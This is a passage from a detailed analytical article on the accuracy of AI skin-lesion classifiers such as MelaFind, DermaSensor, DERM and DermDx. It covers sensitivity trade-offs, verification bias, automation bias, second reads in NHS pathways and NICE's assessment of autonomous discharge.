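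The MelaFind trial shows why this argument matters for sensitive devices. Of its 127 melanomas, 57 were in situ, meaning they had not grown beyond the top layer of the skin. The 70 invasive ones had a median thickness of 0.36 mm, and only two were thicker than 1 mm. Nobody can know how many of the 127 would have become dangerous, because the dermatologists removed them all. As an illustration, if half of the in situ melanomas would have stayed harmless, MelaFind would have found 97 melanomas that mattered instead of 125, and flagged 14.2 other lesions for each one instead of 10.8.

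A loss matrix could account for overdiagnosis with an extra column for harmless melanomas. Excising one would have a higher loss than excising an ordinary mole, because the patient also receives a cancer diagnosis. But no test can yet reliably distinguish harmless melanomas from dangerous ones.

Pathologists also disagree about borderline lesions. In the MelaFind trial, a third pathologist broke ties, and when only one pathologist diagnosed melanoma, that pathologist did a second, blind reading. DermaSensor's study used two to five pathologists per lesion. The pivotal study counted severely atypical moles as cancers, but the device's repeatability test left them out of the malignant group because pathologists disagree about them so often.

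The FDA's slides for the 2022 panel report that expert pathologists reading difficult pigmented lesions reached a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also report that local pathologists recognised 84.9% of the lesions that a consensus panel called positive and 98.1% of those it called negative. The 1.9% error rate on negative lesions matters because a sensitive device sends pathologists many harmless lesions. At that rate, local pathologists reading MelaFind's 1,300 false alarms would have mistakenly given about 25 of them a serious diagnosis.

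Defenders of high sensitivity argue that doctors can't tell which early melanomas will spread, and that waiting to find out is dangerous. The FDA's slides give five-year survival as 99% for melanomas found while still local, 71% for those that have reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and 32% for those that have spread to distant parts of the body. Defenders consider an unneeded excision a small harm by comparison. They can also point out that more than half of the melanomas in the MelaFind trial were already invasive, and that dermatologists had chosen all of them for removal before the device produced a result.

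The reply is strong for an individual patient with a worrying lesion, but it is a weaker defence of flagging nine lesions in ten, because overdiagnosis inflates the 99% survival figure. Every harmless melanoma that doctors find and remove counts as a local cancer that the patient survived. Showing how much good the extra diagnoses do would require comparing deaths, or at least advanced melanomas, between patients assessed with and without a device. The pivotal studies of MelaFind and DermaSensor measured sensitivity and specificity instead.

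### Ten apps for the public

A dermatologist can overrule MelaFind and a family doctor can overrule DermaSensor, but someone checking a mole at home with a phone app has nobody to correct it. Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern University, told the 2022 panel that standards for consumer products would have to be very high and that the technology was not ready yet. In March 2026, the FDA stated that it had not authorised any app for the public to assess skin lesions.

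A Northwestern team with Alam as senior author has tested ten consumer apps. One detected no melanomas, so it would reassure people who have the disease. Others flagged nearly every lesion and belong in the "flag every lesion" column, with 49 false alarms for each cancer at a prevalence of 2%, and probably far more among people who scan every mole they have. Two people with the same kind of mole could get opposite advice, and neither could find out how their app weighs a missed melanoma against an unnecessary appointment.

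## The DERM classifier in two English hospitals

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, also works from smartphone pictures but is used in hospitals rather than at home. Doctors use MelaFind and DermaSensor for advice while they are with the patient, but DERM can work without a doctor present. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, a hospital may release the patient from the urgent cancer pathway on that result alone, which is called autonomous discharge.

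Hospitals are interested because they have too many patients to see. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that urgent UK referrals for suspected skin cancer rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20. Only about 6.5% of the later group had skin cancer. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, report on the use of DERM to sort such referrals at University Hospitals Birmingham and the smaller, mostly rural West Suffolk trust. Their results cover 14,500 patients between July 2021 and October 2022.

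A GP sent each patient to a photography hub, where a photographer or healthcare assistant photographed the lesions with an iPhone and a dermoscope attachment. The staff also excluded lesions that DERM is not meant for, such as open sores and marks under a nail. Patients were eligible for discharge only if DERM had assessed all their lesions and labelled them all benign. Everyone else stayed on the urgent pathway, and a hospital dermatologist reviewed their pictures.

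Neither hospital used autonomous discharge in this period. A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics did a second read of every case marked for discharge, within 48 hours, and could still send the patient to the hospital.

### Targets and the risk hierarchy

DERM gives each lesion a score for each possible diagnosis, and the scores add up to 1. According to Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, each diagnosis has its own threshold, and DERM reports the most serious diagnosis whose score exceeds its threshold, even if another is much more likely. From most to least serious, the diagnoses are melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (a squamous cell carcinoma still confined to the top layer of the skin), actinic keratosis, atypical naevus (an unusual-looking mole) and benign.

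If DERM's melanoma threshold were, say, 5%, it would report melanoma for the invented lesion from the first section, which was probably benign but had an 8% chance of being melanoma. The patient would stay on the urgent pathway.

This risk hierarchy partly serves as a loss matrix, but it considers each disease separately. Suppose the thresholds were 5% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 10% for basal cell carcinoma. A lesion with chances of 4%, 4% and 8% would cross none of them. If it also crossed no pre-cancer threshold, DERM would label it benign despite a 16% chance that it was cancer. A loss matrix would add the three risks together. If all three cancers were equally bad to miss, anyone with a cost ratio above about five would refer this patient.

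The hierarchy also leads DERM to label many cancers as more dangerous types than they are. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London that included 46 basal cell carcinomas. At the thresholds hospitals were then using, DERM labelled 21 of them correctly and another 21 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The patients whose cancers received these more alarming labels would still have reached a dermatologist.

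Skin Analytics set DERM's thresholds to meet sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. These targets are the closest DERM comes to stating the costs of errors. They rank the diseases, but they give basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer, the same rank as actinic keratosis, which isn't. They also set no limit on false alarms.

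As with ADAE, a sensitivity target doesn't imply a fixed cost ratio, so the gap between the 95% and 90% targets doesn't mean the company thinks a missed melanoma is only slightly worse than a missed actinic keratosis.

### The 2022 update

In April 2022 Skin Analytics updated DERM in both hospitals from what Thomas and colleagues call version A to version B. They explain that the company was confident version B would clear more benign lesions while keeping its target sensitivity for malignancies. In the table, "lesions needing referral" are cancers, pre-cancers and atypical naevi, and such a lesion counts as missed if DERM labelled it benign.

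| | Birmingham, A | Birmingham, B | West Suffolk, A | West Suffolk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions with a final diagnosis | 4,635 | 2,585 | 709 | 642 |
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 95.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Cancers labelled as a cancer | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sensitivity for lesions needing referral | 93.4% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Specificity for benign lesions | 49.4% | 73.4% | 40.7% | 70.1% |

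For cancers, version B had higher sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. The share of cancer labels that were correct still fell, from 25.3% to 17.4% in Birmingham and from 28.5% to 23.1% in West Suffolk, because cancer was rarer among the lesions in the second period. The two Birmingham cancers that version B didn't label as cancer were basal cell carcinomas that it labelled as Bowen's disease, so those patients stayed on the pathway too. All the additional misses were pre-cancers and atypical naevi.

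We can put a price on the exchange. Among 1,000 Birmingham lesions with the same mix as in the second period, 298 need referral and 702 are benign. At its measured rates, version A would miss about 20 of the 298 and clear 347 of the 702. Version B would miss about 38 and clear 516. The update therefore leaves 18 more lesions undetected and spares 169 benign ones a referral, or about nine for each. West Suffolk's figures also give about nine. (With the mix from Birmingham's first period, when more lesions needed referral, the figure is about six.)

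A clinic that thinks a missed pre-cancer is worse than nine unneeded referrals should have preferred version A. In the invented loss matrix, discharging a patient with an actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer, was as bad as two unneeded excisions. Under that matrix, version B was the better program unless an unneeded referral does less than about a fifth of the harm of an unneeded excision.

Many dermatologists would probably have accepted the trade-off, but it was a judgement about harm that reached the hospitals as a software update. Both versions had the same sensitivity targets, so anyone who looked only at the targets would have missed the change. Thomas and colleagues do not report whether the hospitals' doctors weighed the missed pre-cancers against the saved appointments.

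The patients also changed between the two periods, so the software may not account for the whole difference. Cancers made up 16% of the Birmingham lesions with a final diagnosis in the first period and 7% in the second. The share of patients under 40 rose from 19% to 22%. DERM flags nearly all cancers, so a smaller share of them lowers its sensitivity for the whole group that needs referral, even if the program stays the same. Applying version A's hit rates to the second period's share of cancers gives a sensitivity of 91% to 93%. This is a range because version A did not label 30 cancers as cancer, and it is not known how many of those it called benign. On this estimate, the smaller share of cancers explains only one or two of the six percentage points that Birmingham lost. A change in the mix of pre-cancers could explain more.

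Neither version was tested much on dark skin. Patients with the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types had 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, one of which was a cancer. DERM referred that cancer but cleared only 39 of the 88 benign lesions.

### What the second readers found

The second readers disagreed with DERM often.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
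| Discharges overturned by the second reader | 583 | 734 |
| Cancers found among those overturned | 12 | 0 |

Without a second read, 12 patients in the first period would have been discharged with a cancer, about one in every 130 that DERM marked for discharge. Eleven of them were in Birmingham. Across the two hospitals, 2.1% of the overturned cases under version A proved to be cancer. The 1.2% that Thomas and colleagues give in their discussion is the figure for West Suffolk alone, where it was one case in 81.

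The second readers also sent on 571 patients who turned out not to have cancer, or 48 for each cancer found. For a hospital with a cost ratio of 49, this would barely have been worthwhile, even before paying for the second readers' time. But that calculation counts only the benefit of finding cancer. The hospital dermatologists discharged only 206 of the 583 patients, so many of the others presumably had something to treat or watch.

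No cancers among 734 is a much better result, and chance is unlikely to explain it. At version A's rate there would have been about 15, and even if cancer had become half as common, seven or eight. But zero in 734 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 250.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient to drop the second read for low-risk lesions, and NICE's *Recommendations* have since conditionally allowed hospitals to use DERM on the urgent pathway while they gather more evidence. But a second read catches only the cancers that the second reader suspects. Across the two periods, the second reader agreed with DERM's decision to discharge 2,027 patients. Thomas and colleagues accepted a dermatologist's opinion as the final diagnosis for a benign lesion, so a cancer that DERM and the second reader both classified as benign would count as a correct discharge.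 This distortion, called verification bias, arises when only suspicious lesions are biopsied.

The main safeguard was to look for discharged patients who came back. By the time of the analysis, nobody discharged by either version of DERM had returned to the same pathway and received a cancer diagnosis for the same lesion. This is somewhat reassuring, but patients with slow-growing cancers might take longer to return, and some patients would go to another hospital.

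### The criticism and the reply

In February 2024 the same journal published a commentary with the same title as the paper. In it, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), from the Royal Cornwall Hospital and Melanoma Institute Australia, argued that the data did not support using DERM alone. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) published a reply, *Response*, three months later.

Anderson and colleagues began with the 3,575 of 14,500 patients whom DERM never assessed. The original paper had given general reasons for leaving them out but no breakdown, and if staff tended to exclude ambiguous cases, the program would look better than it was. In the breakdown given in the reply, the largest groups were 786 lesions too big for the dermoscope, 693 open or ulcerated ones and 588 obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. Another 498 had failed because of the network or the picture quality. Thomas and colleagues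 said that this was not selection bias, because every medical device has a defined use and these patients all went to a dermatologist.

That answers the safety concern well, since DERM could not have sent any of these patients home. But the accuracy figures still apply to only about three-quarters of the patients referred. A hospital that multiplied DERM's benign specificity by all its referrals would overestimate the appointments it could save. DERM marked between 15% and 31% of all cases for discharge, depending on the hospital and the version, and the second readers then overturned about two in five of those decisions.

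The more damaging objection concerns missing diagnoses. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the share of all cases with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% in the first period to 8.0% in the second in Birmingham, and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A change in referrals might have halved the rate at one hospital, but they took the similar fall at both as a sign that many patients in the second period were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. They thought the case counts included these patients as benign, while the accuracy figures left them out.

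Thomas and colleagues rejected the first part of this criticism because patients awaiting a result were counted as not discharged, rather than as benign. They largely accepted the second part. The accuracy figures included only lesions with a final diagnosis, and they agreed that this could have biased the figures, particularly in the second period, and that more missed cancers might emerge. They were reassured by DERM's high sensitivity in the first period, when follow-up was more complete. But the hospitals were using version A then, and the best evidence for dropping the second read comes from version B.

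Missing biopsies could also explain some of the rise in specificity from 49.4% to 73.4%. The lesions waiting for a biopsy are those that someone found suspicious, and many will prove harmless. DERM probably flagged a good number of these harmless lesions, so leaving them out removes false alarms from the count.

A later summary from Skin Analytics covers 21,218 confirmed lesions at seven NHS sites, assessed by the version of DERM in use from 22 April 2022 until July 2023. It reports a sensitivity for skin cancer of more than 97%, which is above the targets but too imprecise to show how many cancers DERM missed. An independent audit from Salford came later.

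The two sides also disagreed about what share of referrals should have been skin cancer. Anderson and colleagues cited a 2004 study in which melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma alone made up about 12% of urgent referrals, against 12.6% for all skin cancers at the two hospitals. Thomas and colleagues replied with national registry data from 2009 to 2021, which put melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and rare skin cancers at 6.5% to 8.5% of referrals, compared with 5.7% in their own data. Birmingham's 4.2% was at the bottom of its local range for those years, and West Suffolk's 6.2% was below its range of 7.0% to 9.9%. The registry data are a better comparison than the 2004 study, but they too suggest that some cancers were missing from the results. Thomas and colleagues attributed this to delayed biopsies, and added that dermatologists working from pictures might themselves misjudge about one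 cancer in twenty.

The last objection was that Thomas and colleagues had left out atypical naevi when they calculated specificity for benign lesions, although telling an odd-looking mole from a melanoma is among the hardest tasks in skin diagnosis. Anderson and colleagues found that version B had classified only 78 of Birmingham's 193 atypical naevi as non-malignant, a specificity of 40.4%. Thomas and colleagues stood by their specificity figures. They replied that these moles are a grey area on which even pathologists disagree, and that both hospitals had agreed to keep any lesion that DERM labelled an atypical naevus on the urgent pathway.

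Including all 193 has little effect on specificity. If "non-malignant" means that DERM labelled the 78 moles benign, Birmingham's figure falls from 73.4% to 70.3%. The effect on sensitivity would be much larger. The original paper counts the discharge of an atypical naevus as a miss, so these moles would account for 78 of the 97 lesions that version B missed in Birmingham, and its sensitivity for everything else that needed referral would be about 97%. Anderson and colleagues count the same discharge as a success. Choosing between these definitions depends on how harmful one thinks it is to send such a patient home, a judgement that a loss matrix would record.

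Skin Analytics seems to have changed its position on atypical naevi. Its *Instructions For Use* (2022), from the year of the update, set a sensitivity target of 90% for them. On the reading above, version B reached about 60% in Birmingham. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2023) omits the target for atypical naevi and leaves the other five unchanged.

### What a hospital could change

The two hospitals helped design their pathways and agreed with the company what should follow each label. A hospital could decide, for example, whether a patient with a probable actinic keratosis saw a dermatologist or went back to the GP for a cream. It could also keep or drop the second read. These choices affect how much harm a wrong label can do. If DERM labels a squamous cell carcinoma as an actinic keratosis, the patient is much safer seeing a dermatologist than being treated with the cream.

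The hospitals chose the action for each label, but they had less control over the thresholds that determined which lesions got which label. Skin Analytics fixed these within each version to meet its own targets. According to the 2022 instructions, DERM comes with default settings that the company selected, and the company manages all updates. A hospital might want higher sensitivity if it is worried about missed melanomas, or higher specificity if it has too many referrals. The instructions allow for other settings, but the company has to agree to any change.

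The instructions leave decisions about patients to a "Pathway Responsible Owner" and make the hospital responsible for the content of the letters that DERM's results trigger. The owner was therefore responsible for discharges, even though the company had chosen the thresholds behind them.

The trial at Chelsea and Westminster gives some idea of how changing DERM's thresholds can affect its results. Marsden and colleagues ran the same version at different settings on 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers.

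| Setting | Cancers flagged (of 67) | Other lesions flagged (of 722) |
|---|---|---|
| Study setting, 91.0% sensitivity | 61 | 121 |
| Setting used in hospitals, 94.0% sensitivity | 63 | 193 |

The more sensitive setting caught two more cancers and flagged 72 more lesions that were not cancer, or 36 for each extra cancer. One of the two cancers was a melanoma that the dermatologist reviewing the pictures had mistaken for a harmless growth of blood vessels. A hospital should choose the more sensitive setting if its cost ratio is above 36, and the other setting if it is lower. Because the figure of 36 depends on only two cancers, it could easily be half or double that.

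Hospitals now have a more formal choice among three operating settings for different kinds of clinic, set out in Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for the fifth version of DERM. The default keeps the targets of 95% and 90%, and the company must still agree to any change from it. The instructions report a sensitivity of 96.9% for melanoma and a specificity of 76.9% for benign lesions at the default. They give no figures for the other two settings, so a hospital would have to ask the company for them before working out which setting suited its cost ratio.

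## The Salford hospital audit

The results from Birmingham and West Suffolk came from a paper that Skin Analytics staff helped to write. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) checked DERM at their own hospital, Salford Royal in Greater Manchester. They followed the first 1,230 lesions referred through the program there, over three months from November 2024. For biopsied lesions, they compared both DERM's label and the dermatologist's diagnosis with the pathology report.

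### Where the lesions went

If DERM gave a lesion a label that called for a clinic visit, the patient went straight to a hospital dermatologist, who could see the label. If DERM marked the lesion for discharge or couldn't analyse the picture, another dermatologist did a second read. The cancer counts below are calculated from the percentages that Earnshaw and colleagues published.

| Route | Lesions | Biopsied | Cancers found |
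|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to clinic | 711 | 318 | 144 |
| Second read of DERM's result | 311 | 35 | 4 |
| Second read because DERM couldn't analyse the picture | 208 | not reported | not reported |

The second readers discharged 231 of the 311 lesions and sent the other 80 to clinic. Earnshaw and colleagues report 274 discharges before a clinic visit, or 22.3% of all the lesions, and credit DERM with saving those appointments. But 43 of the 274 presumably came from the pictures that DERM couldn't analyse, so a dermatologist would have made those decisions without its help. DERM would then have helped discharge about 19% of all the lesions, and each of those discharges also took some of a second reader's time.

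Doctors found cancer in at least 148 of the 1,022 lesions that DERM analysed, or 14%, about twice the share in Birmingham's second period. Only 20 lesions came from patients recorded as Asian or African, far too few to test DERM on dark skin.

### Two ways of being right

Earnshaw and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity from the 353 biopsied lesions, and the accuracy of the exact diagnosis from the 318 that had gone straight to clinic.

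| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers called cancer (of 148) | 141 (95.3%) | 131 (88.5%) |
| Other lesions called something other than cancer (of 205) | 43 (21%) | 125 (61%) |
| Exact diagnosis correct (of 318) | 91 (28.6%) | 196 (61.6%) |
| Type of lesion correct (of 318) | 164 (51.6%) | 240 (75.5%) |

The DERM and dermatologist columns measure different things. DERM reports the most serious diagnosis that crosses its threshold, while the dermatologists' column uses the first diagnosis they wrote on the biopsy request. If a dermatologist writes "probably a harmless mole, please exclude melanoma" and the mole proves to be a melanoma, the dermatologist is counted as having missed it, despite arranging the biopsy that found it. With this scoring, DERM recognised ten more cancers than the dermatologists and raised 82 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra cancer.

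By this measure the dermatologists missed 17 cancers, but they biopsied all 17, so none of those patients went undiagnosed. If each biopsy counts as a positive call, the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, because the calculation includes only biopsied lesions. For the same reason, the calculation can't establish whether DERM or a dermatologist would decide better whom to biopsy.

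Matching the exact diagnosis is harder than matching the type. If DERM labelled a mole melanoma and the pathologist found an abnormal mole, the diagnosis counted as wrong but the type as right, since both arise from pigment cells. The referring GPs, who had no biopsy results and often no dermatoscope training, named the exact diagnosis for 71 of 316 lesions, or 22.5%. DERM's rate was 28.6%, closer to the GPs' rate than to the dermatologists'.

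### Why 21% doesn't describe the pathway

The 21% figure has verification bias because it covers only the benign lesions that worried a doctor enough to biopsy them. Lynch warns of the same bias in his own test set, where every benign lesion had been biopsied and was therefore harder than usual to diagnose.

Salford's counts give some idea of the size of the bias. If DERM marked all 311 lesions in the second row of the first table for discharge, and the lesions nobody biopsied were free of cancer, then DERM marked 31 of the 205 biopsied harmless lesions (15%) for discharge, but 276 of the 669 unbiopsied ones (41%). Its specificity for benign lesions is probably higher than 41%, because the 669 include actinic keratoses and other lesions that DERM is supposed to keep on the pathway.

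The maker's own data contain a much larger gap. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all from Skin Analytics, covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM labelled as benign 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had proved benign. The company's 23.7% is close to Salford's 21%.

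The specificity for a whole pathway depends on how many harmless lesions doctors biopsy:

specificity = b × 23.7% + (1 − b) × 87.1%,

where b is the share of benign lesions that they biopsy. If b is one in ten, the specificity is about 81%. If b is one in two, it is about 55%, with no change in the program. A hospital that compares its own DERM figure with another hospital's therefore needs to know how each one confirmed its benign diagnoses.

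The negative predictive value has the same problem. The 85% that Earnshaw and colleagues give for DERM comes from about 50 biopsied lesions that DERM had not labelled as cancer, so it doesn't show that about one in seven patients sent home would have cancer. Of all 311 lesions that had a second read of DERM's result, four (1.3%) were known to be cancer.

### Seven cancers with reassuring labels

Those four cancers were one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. DERM had labelled all four benign. Under autonomous discharge the patients would have gone home, but the second readers sent them to clinic.

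Salford's four cancers in 311 lesions, or one in 78, is a worse result than in Birmingham and West Suffolk, where second readers found no cancers among the discharges they overturned after the 2022 update. McLauchlan and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 99.5% for skin cancer, or one cancer in 200 lesions labelled benign. At that rate, 311 lesions would contain one or two cancers, so Salford's higher count may be due to chance. With so few cases, Salford's true rate of cancers that a second reader would catch could be from about one in 30 to one in 285.

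DERM labelled three more cancers, an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas, as actinic keratosis. These patients still saw a dermatologist because Salford sent lesions with that label to clinic. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that another hospital might give such patients low priority, and that a long delay could let a melanoma advance.

The published sensitivity of 95.3% counts all seven as misses. If a miss means only that DERM would have sent the patient home, it missed four of 148, for a sensitivity of 97.3%. The right figure for a hospital depends on what it does with patients whose lesions DERM labels as actinic keratosis.

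Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that dropping the second read may be premature, but the case for keeping it depends on costs that their study leaves out. The second readers reviewed 311 lesions and found four cancers, but they also sent 76 lesions to clinic unnecessarily. If a remote review costs a fifth as much as an unneeded appointment, the second read cost the equivalent of about 138 unneeded appointments, or 35 for each cancer found.

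A hospital that considers every missed cancer as bad as 50 unneeded appointments would keep the second read. But three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread. If missing one of those is as bad as ten unneeded appointments and missing the squamous cell carcinoma is as bad as 50, missing all four is as bad as 80, well short of 138. In favour of the second read, some of the 76 probably had a condition that needed treatment, and the absence of melanomas among the four is weak reassurance, since finding none in 311 is compatible with a melanoma rate of up to about one in 100.

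NIHR ARC KSS, a health research collaboration in south-east England, used economic modelling to study the removal of the second read. It found slightly lower costs and slightly better health at every site it modelled, but called the study broadly inconclusive because the data were inconsistent.

### The cancers nobody looked for

The four cancers are a minimum, because the 231 patients whom the second readers discharged had no biopsy, and Earnshaw and colleagues report no long-term follow-up of them. Any cancer that both DERM and the second reader classified as harmless is missing from the results.

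If the second readers catch a share s of the cancers that DERM labels benign, and the clinic then finds every cancer they send on, the 311 lesions contained about 4/s cancers.

| Share of these cancers that second readers catch | Cancers among the 311 lesions | DERM's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.2 | 95.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 94.6% |
| 50% | 8 | 92.8% |
| 25% | 16 | 88.1% |

The top row has some published support but may be too optimistic. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* cites a Cochrane review of seven studies, with 1,588 lesions, in which dermatologists working from pictures had a sensitivity of 94.9% for skin cancer. That figure covers cancers of every appearance, but the ones that matter here are those DERM had already classified as benign. The second reader works from the same pictures, so if a photograph is blurred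 or the cancer looks like an ordinary wart, both are likely to get it wrong. The true share of these cancers that the second reader catches could be well below 95%, and the Salford data can't be used to work out how far below.

The same gap affects the company's much larger collection. McLauchlan and colleagues write that every lesion had a second read "to avoid verification bias". But a dermatologist's opinion was still the final diagnosis for most of the benign lesions, and another 26,183 lesions (22.5%) had no confirmed outcome. The narrow confidence interval around their 99.5%, from 99.4% to 99.6%, accounts for chance but not for either of these problems.

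### When a cautious label looks like a diagnosis

Earnshaw and colleagues were also worried about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer when one's own judgement is better. In their example, DERM gives a lesion a 95% probability of being a benign mole and a 5% probability of being a melanoma. To avoid missing melanomas, the program reports "melanoma". This is a sensible way to decide who needs an appointment, but it can cause problems in the clinic if the dermatologist takes "melanoma" to be the most likely diagnosis.

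At Salford, a cancer label told dermatologists very little about the lesions they went on to biopsy. Before considering the label, the chance that one of these lesions was cancer was 148 in 353, or 42%. Among those that DERM labelled as cancer it was 141 in 303, or 47%. In odds, the label multiplies the chance of cancer by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.953 / 0.79 = 1.2.

A dermatologist who was undecided about such a lesion should have given little weight to the label "melanoma". Doctors found cancer in about one in five of all the lesions that DERM sent straight to clinic.

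The actinic keratosis label can mislead in the opposite direction. Because DERM checks the more serious diagnoses first, this label means that no cancer crossed its threshold. A doctor who knows that has good reason to feel reassured and may prescribe a cream. That reassurance would have been false for three patients at Salford, who were fortunate that a dermatologist took a biopsy anyway.

It is unclear whether automation bias affected anyone's care. The dermatologists biopsied 125 lesions that they thought probably weren't cancer and that proved not to be. DERM's label may have made them nervous enough to do some of those biopsies, but dermatologists often biopsy a lesion to rule out a less likely cancer. The label may also have prompted biopsies that found some of the 17 cancers. To separate these effects, the hospital would have had to hide the label from some dermatologists, or ask for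 a diagnosis before showing it. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study as evidence of automation bias, but that study was about deskilling, the loss of a doctor's own ability after working with AI.

They suggest replacing DERM's seven labels with three (malignant, premalignant and benign), which would stop the program from naming the wrong cancer. However, "malignant" would still be wrong for more than half of the biopsied lesions that DERM labelled as cancer, and for a larger share of those that weren't biopsied. A label such as "needs a dermatologist" would be more accurate, because the thresholds were designed for that decision.

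### What happens when doctors see the answer

Reader experiments, in which doctors assess stored cases, give better evidence of how advice changes a diagnosis. In the experiment by Barata and colleagues, dermatologists recognised many more melanomas with the program that leaned towards melanoma. This suggests that the direction of a program's errors affects the diagnoses of the doctors who use it.

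Most of the other results are encouraging. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes that dermatologists in the ADAE study were better at telling melanomas from other lesions after seeing the ADAE score, although 96% of the participants were white. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* includes a 2023 trial by Winkler in which dermatologists using a program had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.7%. *AI Model Can Aid Physicians in Skin Cancer Diagnoses* (Solomon, 2025) reports that PanDerm, trained on more than two million skin images, improved doctors' diagnosis of skin cancer.

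An average improvement can still hide automation bias. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right. With a program's help, the doctor corrects 15 mistakes but abandons five right answers for the program's wrong ones. The score rises to 80, but five patients are worse off. Readers can see this only if the experiment separately reports the cases where the program was wrong.

The largest recent test, by Anriot and colleagues, compared doctors' performance with PanDerm's, so it couldn't measure how doctors respond to PanDerm's advice. It does suggest which doctors would gain by deferring to PanDerm. According to LaGrego, PanDerm beat only the doctors with under three years' experience and matched those with three to ten. PanDerm's strength in detecting malignancy did not make it better at naming the disease, and Earnshaw and colleagues found the same for DERM.

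DERM and PanDerm err in opposite directions, however. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports that the models in that test cleared 94% to 97% of benign lesions. PanDerm also missed many cancers, and a doctor who deferred to it at that setting would tend to miss them too. A doctor who deferred to DERM's cancer labels would do unnecessary biopsies.

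### DermDx and the 298 cancers

DermDx, a rival program from MetaOptima, had better results in another NHS study. DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a summary from the maker, reports that DermDx identified 296 of 298 confirmed skin cancers among 1,024 lesions from an urgent referral pathway and classified 26.7% of the lesions as low risk. According to the Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence Skin Cancer Screening Study (AI-SCSS)*, Royal Cornwall was the hospital behind the study, which was retrospective and covered consecutive patients. The study's contact is Alexander Anderson, who led the 2024 criticism of DERM's figures.

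| | DERM at Salford | DermDx |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions analysed | 1,022 | 1,024 |
| Known cancers | 148 | 298 |
| Lesions cleared by the program | 311 (30%) | about 273 (27%) |
| Known cancers among those cleared | 4 | 2 |

DermDx cleared almost as many lesions and missed 0.7% of the known cancers, compared with 2.7% for DERM. With only six missed cancers between them, the difference could easily be due to chance. The patients also differed, as cancer made up 29% of the DermDx lesions, twice the share at Salford and more than four times the national figure of about 6.5% for urgent referrals. Cornwall may have more skin cancer, or the study may have included fewer plainly harmless lesions.

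DermEngine describes the scores as calibrated. If they are calibrated for lesions like these, with such a high prevalence of cancer, a score of 5% would correspond to a risk of about 0.9% at a hospital where 6.5% of lesions are cancer. Based on the published counts, about 63% of the lesions that weren't cancer would still have gone to clinic (a specificity of about 37%).

The DermDx study avoids one weakness of the Salford study. The researchers ran DermDx on images of patients whom the hospital had already assessed, so its output couldn't affect who saw a dermatologist or had a biopsy. A cancer that it classified as low risk was as likely to be found as any other. At Salford, a lesion that DERM labelled benign was less likely to reach a clinic, so any cancer in it was less likely to be found. But because the hospital had already assessed the patients, the DermDx study can't show how doctors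 would behave if they saw the score.

The maker presents the 26.7% as clinic visits that DermDx could have saved, but the program's official role is more modest. *MetaOptima Integration*, from Isla, whose software sends images to DermDx, describes it as a second-read tool to supplement a clinician's own diagnosis, never replace it. DermDx would therefore check the dermatologist's diagnosis, reversing the order at Salford, where a dermatologist checked DERM. This should reduce automation bias if doctors record a diagnosis before they see the score. But Isla's software adds the score to the patient's record and uses it to help staff decide which cases to look at first, so some doctors may well see it before they form an opinion.

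## NICE, NHS England and discharge without a dermatologist

Since May 2025, hospitals in England have been able to pay for DERM from their ordinary budgets and discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway on its result alone. NICE allowed this after first proposing to restrict the program to research, though its committee had almost the same accuracy figures both times.

### From research only to conditional use

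NICE reviewed DERM through an early value assessment, a quick process for promising technologies with little evidence behind them. According to NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (2024), the papers for a January committee meeting, a technology can be used while its maker gathers evidence if patients and staff show some acceptance of it, its risks are acceptable and there is acceptable evidence of a potential benefit. If there is significant uncertainty about its risks, its benefits or its place in the NHS, the committee should restrict it to research.

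In the August 2024 draft of *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE's committee asked for more studies before the NHS used DERM, with the money to come from outside core NHS funding. In company data from NHS services, DERM had a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma. The committee pointed out that DERM might therefore misdiagnose 1 in 20 melanomas and discharge those patients.

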